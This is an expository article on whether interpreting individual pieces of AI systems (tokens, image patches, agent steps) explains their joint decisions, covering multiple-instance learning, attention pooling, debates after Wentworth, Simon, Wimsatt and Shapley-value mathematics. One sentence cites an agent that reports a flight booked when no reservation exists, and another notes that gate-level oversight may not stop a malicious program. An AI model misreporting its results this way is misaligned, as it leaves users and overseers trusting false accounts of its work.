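# Explaining system behaviour that emerges from many locally interpretable pieces

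## Pieces, aggregation rules and what counts as an explanation

Interpretability is the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Researchers often study one piece at a time, working out which concept one part of a language model responds to, how strongly one patch of a tissue image points to cancer, or why an AI agent took a particular action. The system's decision usually depends on many pieces at once. For example, a classifier for tissue slides may process thousands of patches before it returns one diagnosis. *Local-to-global transfer* is the degree to which knowledge of the pieces predicts and explains the decision of the whole system, and it can be poor even when every piece is fully understood.

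A *piece* here means whatever unit someone interprets on its own, such as a token (a word or fragment of a word), an image patch, a reasoning step, an action, or one agent in a group. The *aggregation rule* is the function that turns many pieces into one decision. Suppose a classifier gives every token in a document a hostility score between 0 and 1. Document A has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 score 0.9 and 990 score 0.1. Document B has 1,000 tokens that all score 0.3. The choice of rule can change which document is judged more hostile: B is if the system averages the scores (0.3 against 0.108), but A is if it takes the maximum (0.9 against 0.3).

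The same token scores can be correct and still support opposite rankings of two documents, depending on how they are aggregated. Document A might be a polite letter with one threat in it, and document B a letter that is sour throughout. A moderator looking for threats wants the maximum score, which ranks A higher, while someone studying tone probably wants the mean, which ranks B higher.

The rule also settles what happens when a piece changes. Swap one of A's ten hostile tokens for a neutral one that scores 0.1, and the mean falls by 0.0008. Swap all ten and it falls by 0.008, exactly ten times as much. Under the maximum, swapping any one of them does nothing, because nine others still score 0.9, yet swapping all ten takes the result from 0.9 down to 0.1. This is an *interaction*: an effect of several pieces together that is not the sum of their separate effects. It makes trouble for any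 *attribution score*, a number for how much one piece contributed to a decision. Someone who computed attribution by swapping tokens one at a time would give all 1,000 tokens in A a score of zero. (Shapley values, which average a piece's effect over many combinations of the others, would assign most of the credit to the ten.)

The same thing happens when the pieces are whole attempts at a task. If an AI agent succeeds three times in four and makes three independent attempts, the chance that all three succeed is about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The 42% figure comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by the AI developer Anthropic.

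### Pieces inside a language model

Token scores in a real language model are less local than the example suggests. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

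Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one and adds up information from the positions in those proportions. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

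The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence. A few layers later, its vector differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, because attention has added information from earlier words. By the middle of the network, a token's vector partly describes the text before it, so a researcher who interprets that vector is already interpreting information combined from several tokens.

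The numbers in these vectors are the model's *activations*. The network's individual units, its neurons, often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers instead look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that respond to a concept people can name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to have a causal role, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour tied to the concept. They add that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

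A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is one tool for finding features. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary $D$, so that $h \approx Dz$ with most of the numbers in $z$ equal to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Someone then has to name each feature, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most.

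To train a *probe*, a researcher starts with a known property and labelled examples of it, then fits a small classifier (often plain logistic regression) to predict the label from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, and the same is true for an SAE feature, even one with a good name.

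### Bags and instances

*Multiple-instance learning* (MIL) formalises the relation between pieces and wholes. The training data come in *bags* of *instances*, and only the bags have labels. In pathology, a typical use, a slide image can have billions of pixels, too many to process at once, so software cuts it into patches. The available diagnosis applies to the whole slide.

The field began with a chemical problem. As Foulds and Frank recount in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, early researchers wanted to predict which molecules smell of musk. A molecule can take many shapes, and they assumed that it smells musky if and only if at least one shape binds to a certain target site. That is the *standard MIL assumption*. Every instance has a hidden label $y_k$, either 0 or 1, and the label of the bag is

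$$Y = \max_k y_k.$$

A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, stress that a negative label settles every instance in the bag, while a positive label establishes only that at least one instance is positive. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, consider a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag. It is right about 99% of those instances but wrong about every one of the bags, because a single false alarm turns a bag positive. In a positive bag, once the same classifier has found one true positive, it can mislabel every other instance and the bag's label will still be correct. Accuracy on the pieces can therefore be much higher or much lower than accuracy on the final decisions.

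Often no single instance is enough. A picture of a beach needs both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone the open sea. One car is not a traffic jam. Foulds and Frank describe a hierarchy of assumptions that covers such cases. Let $c_i$ be the number of instances of type $i$ in the bag. The most general rule in the hierarchy makes a bag positive when

$$t_i \le c_i \le z_i \quad \text{for every required type } i.$$

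Without the upper limits $z_i$, the rule becomes a set of minimum counts, which fits the traffic jam. If every minimum is also one, the rule requires only that each type be present, which fits the beach. With just one required type, it is the standard assumption again. When all instances contribute equally, as in a mean, Foulds and Frank call this the *collective assumption*. Carbonneau and colleagues use that name more loosely, for any rule in which more than one instance defines the label.

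Some plausible rules fall outside the hierarchy. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) includes an exclusive-or rule, under which a bag is positive if it contains cells of population 1 or population 2 but not both. The rule is meant to represent tumours in which two cell communities do worse together, for instance because the mixture responds better to a drug. Under this rule, a cell from population 2 makes a bag positive when population 1 is absent and negative when it is present, so no fixed score computed from that cell alone can be right in both bags.

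Raff and Holt write the general case in a form that makes the difficulty plain. A function $h$ assigns each instance to one of $K$ concepts or to a null class of irrelevant items, and a second function $g$ decides from the tallies:

$$Y = g(c_1, \ldots, c_K), \qquad c_k = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[h(x) = k].$$

The musk molecule, beach and tumour examples differ in $g$. A researcher who can correctly interpret every instance knows $h$ but may know nothing about $g$.

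### Attention pooling

A designer can fix the aggregation rule in advance or let the network learn it. The best-known learned rule comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. A network first turns each instance into a vector $\mathbf{h}_k$. A second, smaller network gives each vector a weight, and the bag's vector $\mathbf{z}$ is the weighted sum:

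$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{\mathbf{w}^\top \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\}}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \sum_k a_k \mathbf{h}_k.$$

The parameters $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are learned in training. The fraction is a *softmax*, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. A classifier then turns $\mathbf{z}$ into the probability that the bag is positive.

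A learned rule can rank the two documents either way. As a simplification, let each token's vector be just its hostility score $s$, and let its weight be proportional to $\exp(\beta s)$, where $\beta$ is learned in training. With $\beta = 0$, all weights are equal and the rule is the mean, so B ranks higher. With $\beta = 10$, the ten hostile tokens in A get about 97% of the weight, A's total rises to 0.87, and the rule behaves almost like a maximum. The ranking flips at a $\beta$ of about 4.4, so we can't tell from the token scores alone which document the system ranks higher.

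Ilse and colleagues present the weights as a way to find the key instances in a bag, an idea that later researchers tested on synthetic bags with known answers. The weights need some care to interpret, for two reasons. The denominator in the formula sums over the whole bag, so a piece's weight changes when other pieces are added or removed, even if the piece itself stays the same. A weight also measures only how much a vector counts in the sum, not how the classifier uses the sum.

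A system that adds up its pieces need not be simple. According to a theorem that the paper cites, any score that does not depend on the order of the instances can be written as $g\left(\sum_{x} f(x)\right)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. This includes the exclusive-or rule. One therefore learns very little from knowing that a system sums over its pieces, unless one also knows something about $f$ and $g$.

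### When order matters

MIL treats the instances in a bag as unordered and independent, which is a fair approximation for patches on a slide but a bad one for agents. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, observing the results and choosing what to do next. Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations, reasoning, actions and results in one run. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

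Mistakes in a trajectory can also compound, since each step works on what earlier steps left behind. A wrong assumption at step 3 can ruin the run unless a later step corrects it. A *decisive error* is a step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success, so identifying one requires some view of how the rest of the run would then have gone. Most current methods for tracing a computation through a network explain how it generates one specific token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, as a trajectory does, remains hard to summarise.

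### Three tests of an explanation

Plausibility is a weak guide to whether an explanation of the whole system is good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a case in which two research teams studying the same algorithmic task produced seemingly valid accounts of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were incompatible. Three tests with different requirements help to sort such accounts.

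The *prediction test* is whether the explanation lets someone predict the system's decision on inputs that weren't used to build it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish fit to the data at hand from success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and this test measures the second. Accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 95% of documents are harmless, a person who always answers "harmless" is right 95% of the time with no explanation. Barez and colleagues therefore score an explanation by subtracting how often people predict correctly without it from how often they do with it.

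The *intervention test* asks whether the explanation predicts what happens when pieces change. It is the usual test of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the decision. Prediction alone cannot establish this. If every threatening letter in a collection also happens to lack a signature, then "unsigned" predicts the classifier's verdict perfectly, and adding a signature may change nothing. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as

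$$s(S, x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ measures the behaviour of interest, and $\tilde{h}_S$ is a set of reference values that replace the activations of $S$. An attribution score passes if it tracks this quantity. They also separate necessity, where removing the components disrupts the behaviour, from sufficiency, where the components alone preserve it. Under the maximum, any one of document A's ten hostile tokens is sufficient for the score of 0.9, and none of them is necessary.

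The *brevity test* asks whether the explanation is short enough for a person to use. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would pass the other two tests but would be too long to help anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer several measures of simplicity, including description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation given what the reader already knows. Lists of readable pieces get long quickly. An SAE that keeps 32 features active per token, a common setting, yields 32,000 feature readings at a single layer for a document of 1,000 tokens.

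How short an accurate explanation can be depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the researcher's skill. For document A under the maximum, the explanation can list the ten tokens and say that any one of them would have been enough. For document B under the mean, no short list of tokens explains the result, because each token contributes only a thousandth of it. The only short explanation that is also true is that the document is mildly hostile throughout.

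## Arguments over whether understanding the parts explains the whole

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that interpretability is not composable, meaning that someone can understand every piece of a system and how the pieces connect, yet be unable to interpret the whole. He used his own knowledge as the example. He understands transistors well enough for digital circuits, where a high voltage at one terminal lets current flow between two others. He also understands how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code for that processor, write a compiler for a language such as Python, and program and train a neural network from scratch. He still doesn't know what goes on inside a trained network.

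His list leaves out the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which nobody can read off the training code. Adding them changes little, because a full account of the network's arithmetic fails the brevity test.

Nobody expects an AI system to be interpretable just because its transistors are, but people propose dividing a network or a task into manageable chunks, for instance by hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. Wentworth warned that combining the chunks becomes harder as their number grows, since each has to be combined with the others. Ten thousand circuits form about 50 million pairs, and some interactions involve more than two circuits. He made the same point about oversight, arguing that a person could watch each logic gate while a program runs, see nothing wrong with any of them, and do almost nothing to prevent the program from behaving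 maliciously.

Wentworth allowed an exception for groups of very capable agents. If each agent wants the group to behave well and can model the others, it can work out which of its own actions will produce that behaviour. Agents that can't see the whole system can't do this, and he thought people in large organisations are usually in that position.

### Replies to Wentworth

Most replies accepted the logic but disputed how much follows from it. One respondent wrote that people who want to split hard problems into small tasks believe engineers can choose to combine interpretable pieces into an interpretable system, not that every combination will be interpretable. Engineers already do this, the respondent said, in chip factories with billions of components and in the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The respondent agreed that combining the pieces is the central problem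 but saw it as engineering more than research, and conceded that equally powerful but uninterpretable systems might be much easier to build. Another respondent doubted the examples, arguing that people understand such systems at a high level but not well enough for solid guarantees.

The examples also differ from a trained network in a way that supports Wentworth's argument. Kernel developers decide how the parts may communicate, and they can rewrite a part that confuses them. Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce an error, and it does not reward parts that a person could study separately. The Linux kernel is better evidence about systems that people assemble from several models, because a designer chooses which messages pass between those models.

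Another reply argued that safety depends on the interfaces between components. If components interact only through clean interfaces, with few odd side effects, even a fairly large network of well-behaved components may be safe. Wentworth called this a good description of the disagreement, but he rejected the idea that natural language is a good interface because he considers it leaky and lossy. He wrote that people seldom disagree about what "tree" means, but a client often fails to tell a seller what they want.

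Another defence of low-level work is that it provides a foundation for studying larger structures, even if it doesn't explain the whole directly. Someone who understands transistors can treat them as switches, ignore voltages, and study how switches form a memory. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of neural networks, defends its small-scale work this way. It asks whether networks contain larger structures comparable to a heart or a respiratory system, and describes making that search rigorous as a central motivation for the low-level research. This defence depends on the prediction that such structures exist and that a simplified description of them will stay accurate. Treating a transistor as a switch works because engineers designed chips to allow it, but nobody designed the parts of a trained network to allow a similar simplification.

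By the end, the two sides were close. Wentworth's critics granted that readable pieces are not enough to explain the whole, and Wentworth had claimed only that combining them was a hard, unsolved problem, not that it was impossible.

### Simon on nearly decomposable systems

The social scientist Herbert Simon had described the difficulty in similar terms sixty years earlier, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Inferring the properties of such a system is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. A person can therefore believe that the parts fully determine the whole and still have to study the whole in practice.

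Simon was nevertheless hopeful, because he thought that complex systems are often hierarchies of subsystems. He explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and so on, so he loses very little work when interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which supports the same conclusion.) Simon argued that evolution likewise reaches complex forms much faster when stable intermediate forms exist.

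It is unclear whether the parable extends to neural networks. Training doesn't assemble a network out of finished parts, and an interruption loses almost no work because training can resume from the last saved copy. The pressure that made Hora's watches modular is therefore largely absent.

Simon called a system that a scientist can take apart *nearly decomposable*, meaning that its parts affect one another only weakly. *Complex systems* (2011), a commentary on his work, explains that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts Simon's example of heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. If heat passes a hundred times more easily between cubicles in the same room than between rooms, the cubicles in a room soon reach a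 common temperature, and over a few minutes one can predict a cubicle's temperature from its own room alone. Over a day, the other rooms also matter, but only through their average temperatures.

A language model may not meet this condition. Simon observed that nerve cells and telephone wires permit strong, specific interactions at great distances, which makes nearness a poorer guide to structure. Attention permits similar interactions between distant tokens in a transformer. According to *Simon on complexity* (2013), nonlinearity also makes it harder to disentangle the influence of connected subsystems, because small differences at the start can lead to large differences in outcome. For example, an agent that misreads one digit of an account number early in a run can pay the wrong person even if it does everything afterwards correctly.

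### Wimsatt's conditions for a mere aggregate

*Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, by the philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), builds on three categories from the biologist Richard Levins. The properties of an *aggregate* system are statistics of its parts, such as a mean. In a *composed* system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement matters, but one can still learn everything about each part by studying it in isolation. The parts of an *evolved* system have developed together and may be hard even to identify. Wentworth's transistors and the Linux kernel both belong to composed systems. A trained network looks more like an evolved system, which may explain why both sides of the dispute could find good examples.

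*Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997) gives four conditions for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. Mass meets all four. Rearranging a rock's pieces, or exchanging one for an equivalent piece, leaves its mass unchanged. Adding a piece changes the amount of mass but nothing else about it. Weighing the pieces in groups and adding up the results gives the same total. Each piece contributes the same mass whatever the other pieces are, with no cooperation or inhibition between them.

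The conditions distinguish between three aggregation rules used in the earlier examples: a sum of token scores, a maximum of token scores, and the exclusive-or rule for tumours with two cell populations.

| Condition | Sum | Maximum | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the pieces changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a piece changes only the amount | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results for groups combine into the result for the whole | Yes | Yes | No |
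| Each piece contributes the same whatever the others are | Yes | No | No |

The maximum fails only the last condition, as document A's interchangeable hostile tokens showed. It meets the third because the largest of several group maxima is still the overall maximum. Under the exclusive-or rule, adding a single cell can turn a positive sample negative. Grouping fails under this rule too. If a sample is split into two halves that each contain one population, both halves are positive, but the whole is positive only if they contain the same population. We therefore can't work out the result for the whole from the results for the halves, but we can if we instead record which populations each half contains. Whether groups can stand in for their members thus depends on what information we keep about each group. Wimsatt likewise points out that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees,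 and that this can vary with how the system is divided into parts.

Each of the two rules that fail is easy to explain in a sentence. Wimsatt makes a similar point with an electronic oscillator, which consists of an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates alone, but a theory derives the oscillation's frequency from their properties and connections. Wimsatt calls the oscillation *emergent*, meaning that it depends on how the parts are organised, and considers this fully compatible with explaining it through the parts. When a property fails the four conditions, a list of the pieces won't be enough to explain it, and the missing knowledge is about how they are organised.

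Wimsatt also warns that people easily mistake a system for a mere aggregate of its parts. For instance, a maximum looks additive if every test document has exactly one hostile token, because neutralising that token accounts for the whole change in the score. The redundancy shows only in documents with two or more hostile tokens.

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through the interactions step by step. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, has rules that fit in a few lines, but one generally has to run a large pattern to learn what it will eventually do. If a trained network's decisions were all weakly emergent, anyone could compute them from the weights, but no shorter explanation would exist. That is difficult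 to establish, because failing to find a shorter explanation doesn't prove that there isn't one.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Researchers can test this worry on a chip, because a short explanation of how it works is already known. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring. The resulting simulator gave access to all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up one of three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*).

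In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped one. These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which different games happen to use differently while starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

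Observing the transistors was misleading in other ways. Some transistors' switching rates were strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display directly helps set that brightness. They also measured 64 transistors together and found coordination that was mostly undetectable in pairs. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how many would switch at once.

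Some results were correct. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six patterns produced some that tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. An analysis of which regions influence which showed that the registers, which store small amounts of data, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but it missed some of the accumulator's influence on the registers. These results fell far short of what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

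By the three tests of an explanation, the simulator does well on prediction and intervention, since it reproduces the chip's behaviour and shows what happens when a transistor fails. It does badly on brevity, since the textbook account is much shorter and describes adders and registers, each made of many transistors. The study therefore supports Wentworth's claim that knowledge of the pieces can fall far short of explaining the whole, but it also supports his critics, because a good high-level explanation of this system exists.

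It is less certain how far the result generalises. Jonas and Kording studied one chip during start-up, and judged for themselves whether the results gave a satisfying understanding. They suggest that disabling transistors would reveal more if the experimenter also controlled which instructions the chip was executing, and that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for them. Researchers can often control a neural network's inputs that precisely, but they rarely know in advance what the equivalent of an adder is.

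### The claim about agent systems

The argument returned in 2026, this time about agents. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) accept that existing methods work well on individual components, especially those that process perceptions, but question how useful the results are to an investigator after the whole system fails. A heat map over pixels, a set of attention weights and a log of tool calls use different units, so comparing them does not show which component was at fault. The fault is even harder to trace when its effects are delayed. A perception error at one step may restrict the agent's reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool two steps after that, but cause no visible failure until the seventh step. If the system serves many users at once, a failure can leave thousands of component-level explanations to sort through.

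These difficulties are plausible, and the delayed-error scenario shows clearly why explaining one step may not explain a run. But Zhu and colleagues run no experiments, so they don't show how often such errors occur or that investigators with component-level tools fail to trace them. They recommend building synthetic benchmarks with planted failures, which would be a way to find out.

Their most technical argument concerns SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Calculating a Shapley value requires the system's performance with every subset of its components, and they argue that most subsets of an agent make no sense, since an agent without perception can't do anything. They add that the components multiply one another's effects, so their contributions don't separate. This goes too far. Shapley values do not require additive effects, and if a subset of components always fails,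 its performance is simply zero. Suppose an agent has $n$ components and succeeds only when all of them work:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains all } n \text{ components} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each component then has a Shapley value of $1/n$. This gives perception, planning and tool use equal credit in every such system, which is useless to someone looking for the cause of a failure. If the system can't run without a component, an investigator can replace that component with a weaker version and measure the difference. The objection is still partly sound, because an attribution can be mathematically correct and not answer the investigator's question.

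Zhu and colleagues also say that system-level failures cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations. This rules out adding up separate explanations of the components, but it leaves open an explanation that includes how they interact. For example, the behaviour of Wimsatt's oscillator isn't the sum of its parts' behaviour, yet engineers explain it through the parts and their connections.

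A second paper from largely the same team, *Position* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026), proposes a remedy. Its framework has five layers of interpretability, from monitoring behaviour to checking safety limits, which operators would apply across five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring would run all the time, and an incident would trigger deeper analysis. The team illustrate this with a system for palliative-care referrals whose decisions drift. The framework traces the drift to the way the system weights its memory and to a handoff between components, and the team state that methods focused on a single model would miss the cause. Supporting that comparison would require giving both kinds of method to investigators who don't know the cause and counting how often each group finds it.

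In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues separate failures in a single generated text from failures that develop over a trajectory. They note that almost nobody has applied methods for studying a model's internal computations to agents. Little evidence therefore existed on whether understanding the parts explains the whole, though researchers have begun to study the internal computations of a web-browsing agent over the course of its runs.

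One counterexample is enough to show that understanding the parts doesn't always explain the whole, and Wentworth supplied one. Argument alone can't establish how often it fails to, because Wentworth and his critics each chose an example that suited their point, a trained network for him and the Linux kernel for them. Mathematical proofs can answer the question for particular kinds of system, as some hardness results for ensembles do. For the systems people use, someone has to compare what the pieces suggest with what the whole system does over many decisions, and count the disagreements.

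## Mathematical results on attributing and explaining a joint decision

The best-known attribution score is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the question is how players should split what they earned together. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ pieces, and let $v(S)$ be the system's output when only the pieces in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is

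$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference in brackets is the change in output when piece $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the pieces. A piece's Shapley value is therefore its average effect over all orderings, and the values of all the pieces add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

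With two pieces there are only two orders, so the calculation is short. The table shows the calculation for three rules, where an output of 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". The last column gives the interaction between the two pieces, $v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing)$.

| Rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Shapley value of each piece | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
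| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Under AND, the first piece added changes nothing and the second turns the output on. Under OR, the first turns the output on and the second changes nothing. Each piece comes first in half of the orders, so its average effect is one half under both rules. Under exclusive-or, the first piece turns the output on and the second turns it off, so each piece's effects average to zero.

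Suppose a classifier flags a letter, and an attribution method gives two of its sentences a score of one half each. The writer can't tell from these scores whether deleting one sentence would clear the letter, because they are the same under AND, where it would, and under OR, where it wouldn't. The zeros under exclusive-or are more misleading, since both pieces appear irrelevant even though removing either one would reverse the decision. The interaction distinguishes the three rules. It is positive when the decision requires both pieces and negative when they duplicate or cancel each other.

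The scores coincide because the Shapley value shares out every interaction equally among the pieces involved. Any $v$ can be written in exactly one way as

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|},$$

where $m(T)$ is what the group $T$ adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it. Under AND, the pieces add nothing alone and 1 as a pair, which gives each of them 1/2. Under OR, each adds 1 alone and the pair adds −1, so each gets 1 − 1/2. Under exclusive-or the pair adds −2, and each piece gets 1 − 1.

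These results depend on how a missing piece is treated. The table treats it as absent, but many tools replace it with random values. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) also does this, defining $v(S)$ as the expected output when the pieces outside $S$ vary at random. If a coin flip decides whether each piece outside $S$ is present, the scores become 3/8 for AND, 1/8 for OR and −1/4 for exclusive-or, which distinguishes the three. But with three pieces, all present, a majority vote and a rule that outputs yes for any odd number of pieces both give every piece a score of 1/6. In general, a list of $n$ scores cannot record how a system treats all $2^n$ groups of pieces.

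### When additive scores are exact

Adding up scores gives the right output for every group of pieces if and only if the system has the form

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i .$$

In that case $\phi_i = a_i$ and every interaction is zero. This is Wimsatt's condition that each piece contributes the same amount regardless of the others. The mean of a document's token scores satisfies this condition, provided a neutral token replaces each deleted one to keep the length fixed.

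A threshold can make a decision non-additive even when the underlying score is additive. Suppose a system adds the scores of two tokens, each worth 0.4. If it flags any total above 0.3, either token is enough to trigger a flag, so the decision follows OR. If it flags only totals above 0.7, both tokens are needed, so the decision follows AND. Most decisions people care about involve a threshold like this, so an exact explanation of the score may still explain the decision poorly.

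Shapley values add up to the right total for the full input under any rule, by definition, so checking the total doesn't test whether the scores are right for smaller groups. Under OR, two pieces each get a score of 1/2, which implies that deleting one would cut the output to 1/2, but the output stays at 1.

Reporting the interactions too would solve this in principle, but $n$ pieces form $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more. Ten pieces have 1,013 possible interactions, and twenty have more than a million. A document of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Methods that search for interactions in long prompts therefore rely on nearly all interactions being negligible.

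Stopping at pairs is not always safe either. With more than two pieces, the interaction between pieces $i$ and $j$ depends on which others are already there:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The *Shapley interaction index* averages $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ over the possible groups $S$, with weights $|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!/(n-1)!$. Suppose a document has ten hostile tokens and a system flags it if any token is hostile. For any two of those tokens, $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is −1 when $S$ contains none of the other eight and zero otherwise, so the average is −1/9. Deleting any two hostile tokens from the complete document doesn't change the system's decision, as with the single swaps in document A.

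### How errors in the pieces carry over

So far the judgements about single pieces have all been correct. When some are wrong, the aggregation rule largely determines how much the errors affect the joint decision. Suppose a system flags a document if it flags at least one token, and it wrongly flags each harmless token with probability 1%, independently. A harmless document passes only if all its tokens do. The probability of this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for 100 tokens, and about 0.00004, or one document in 23,000, for 1,000 tokens. For 99% of harmless 1,000-token documents to pass, the false-alarm rate per token has to fall to about one in 100,000.

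Real errors are seldom independent, and their arrangement strongly affects how many documents are classified correctly. If 1% of all tokens are wrongly flagged in a large set of harmless 100-token documents, accuracy per token is 99% however the errors are arranged. If the errors fall independently, 37% of the documents pass with no flagged tokens. None pass if every document contains exactly one error, as in the example from Carbonneau and colleagues, and 99% pass if all the errors are concentrated in 1% of the documents.

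Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, prove that under this rule the error rate on bags is at most the error rate on instances multiplied by the size of the largest bag. With a 1% instance error rate and bags of ten, at most 10% of bags can be wrong, however the errors cluster. With bags of 100 or more, the limit reaches 100%, so it is useless.

The same rule can give the right verdict even when the system misses many hostile tokens. If a document contains ten hostile tokens and the system catches each with an independent probability of one half, it misses all ten about once in 1,000 documents. However, a correct verdict can hide a wrong explanation. If a 1,000-token document contains one hostile token, of a type the system always misses, a 1% false-alarm rate will still produce at least one flag among the 999 harmless tokens more than 99.99% of the time.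 The system then correctly identifies the document as hostile, but every token it flags as a reason is harmless.

Voting can tolerate many more mistakes. If 101 pieces vote and each is right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. In a typical vote around 40 of the pieces are wrong, so an auditor who checked them one by one might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the system was unreliable. The gain comes from the independence. If all 101 pieces make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

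### Learning about pieces from labels on wholes

In multiple-instance learning, good performance on bags doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on bag labels will also identify the instances responsible, though many users hope it will. Carbonneau and colleagues draw two decision boundaries that classify every bag correctly, only one of which also classifies every instance correctly. They also conclude from earlier comparisons that the best classifier for bags is rarely the best one for instances.

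Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, prove that when instances have yes-or-no labels, the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with bag size. Their argument uses the *VC dimension* of a set of classification rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Roughly, the larger the VC dimension, the more examples a learner needs.

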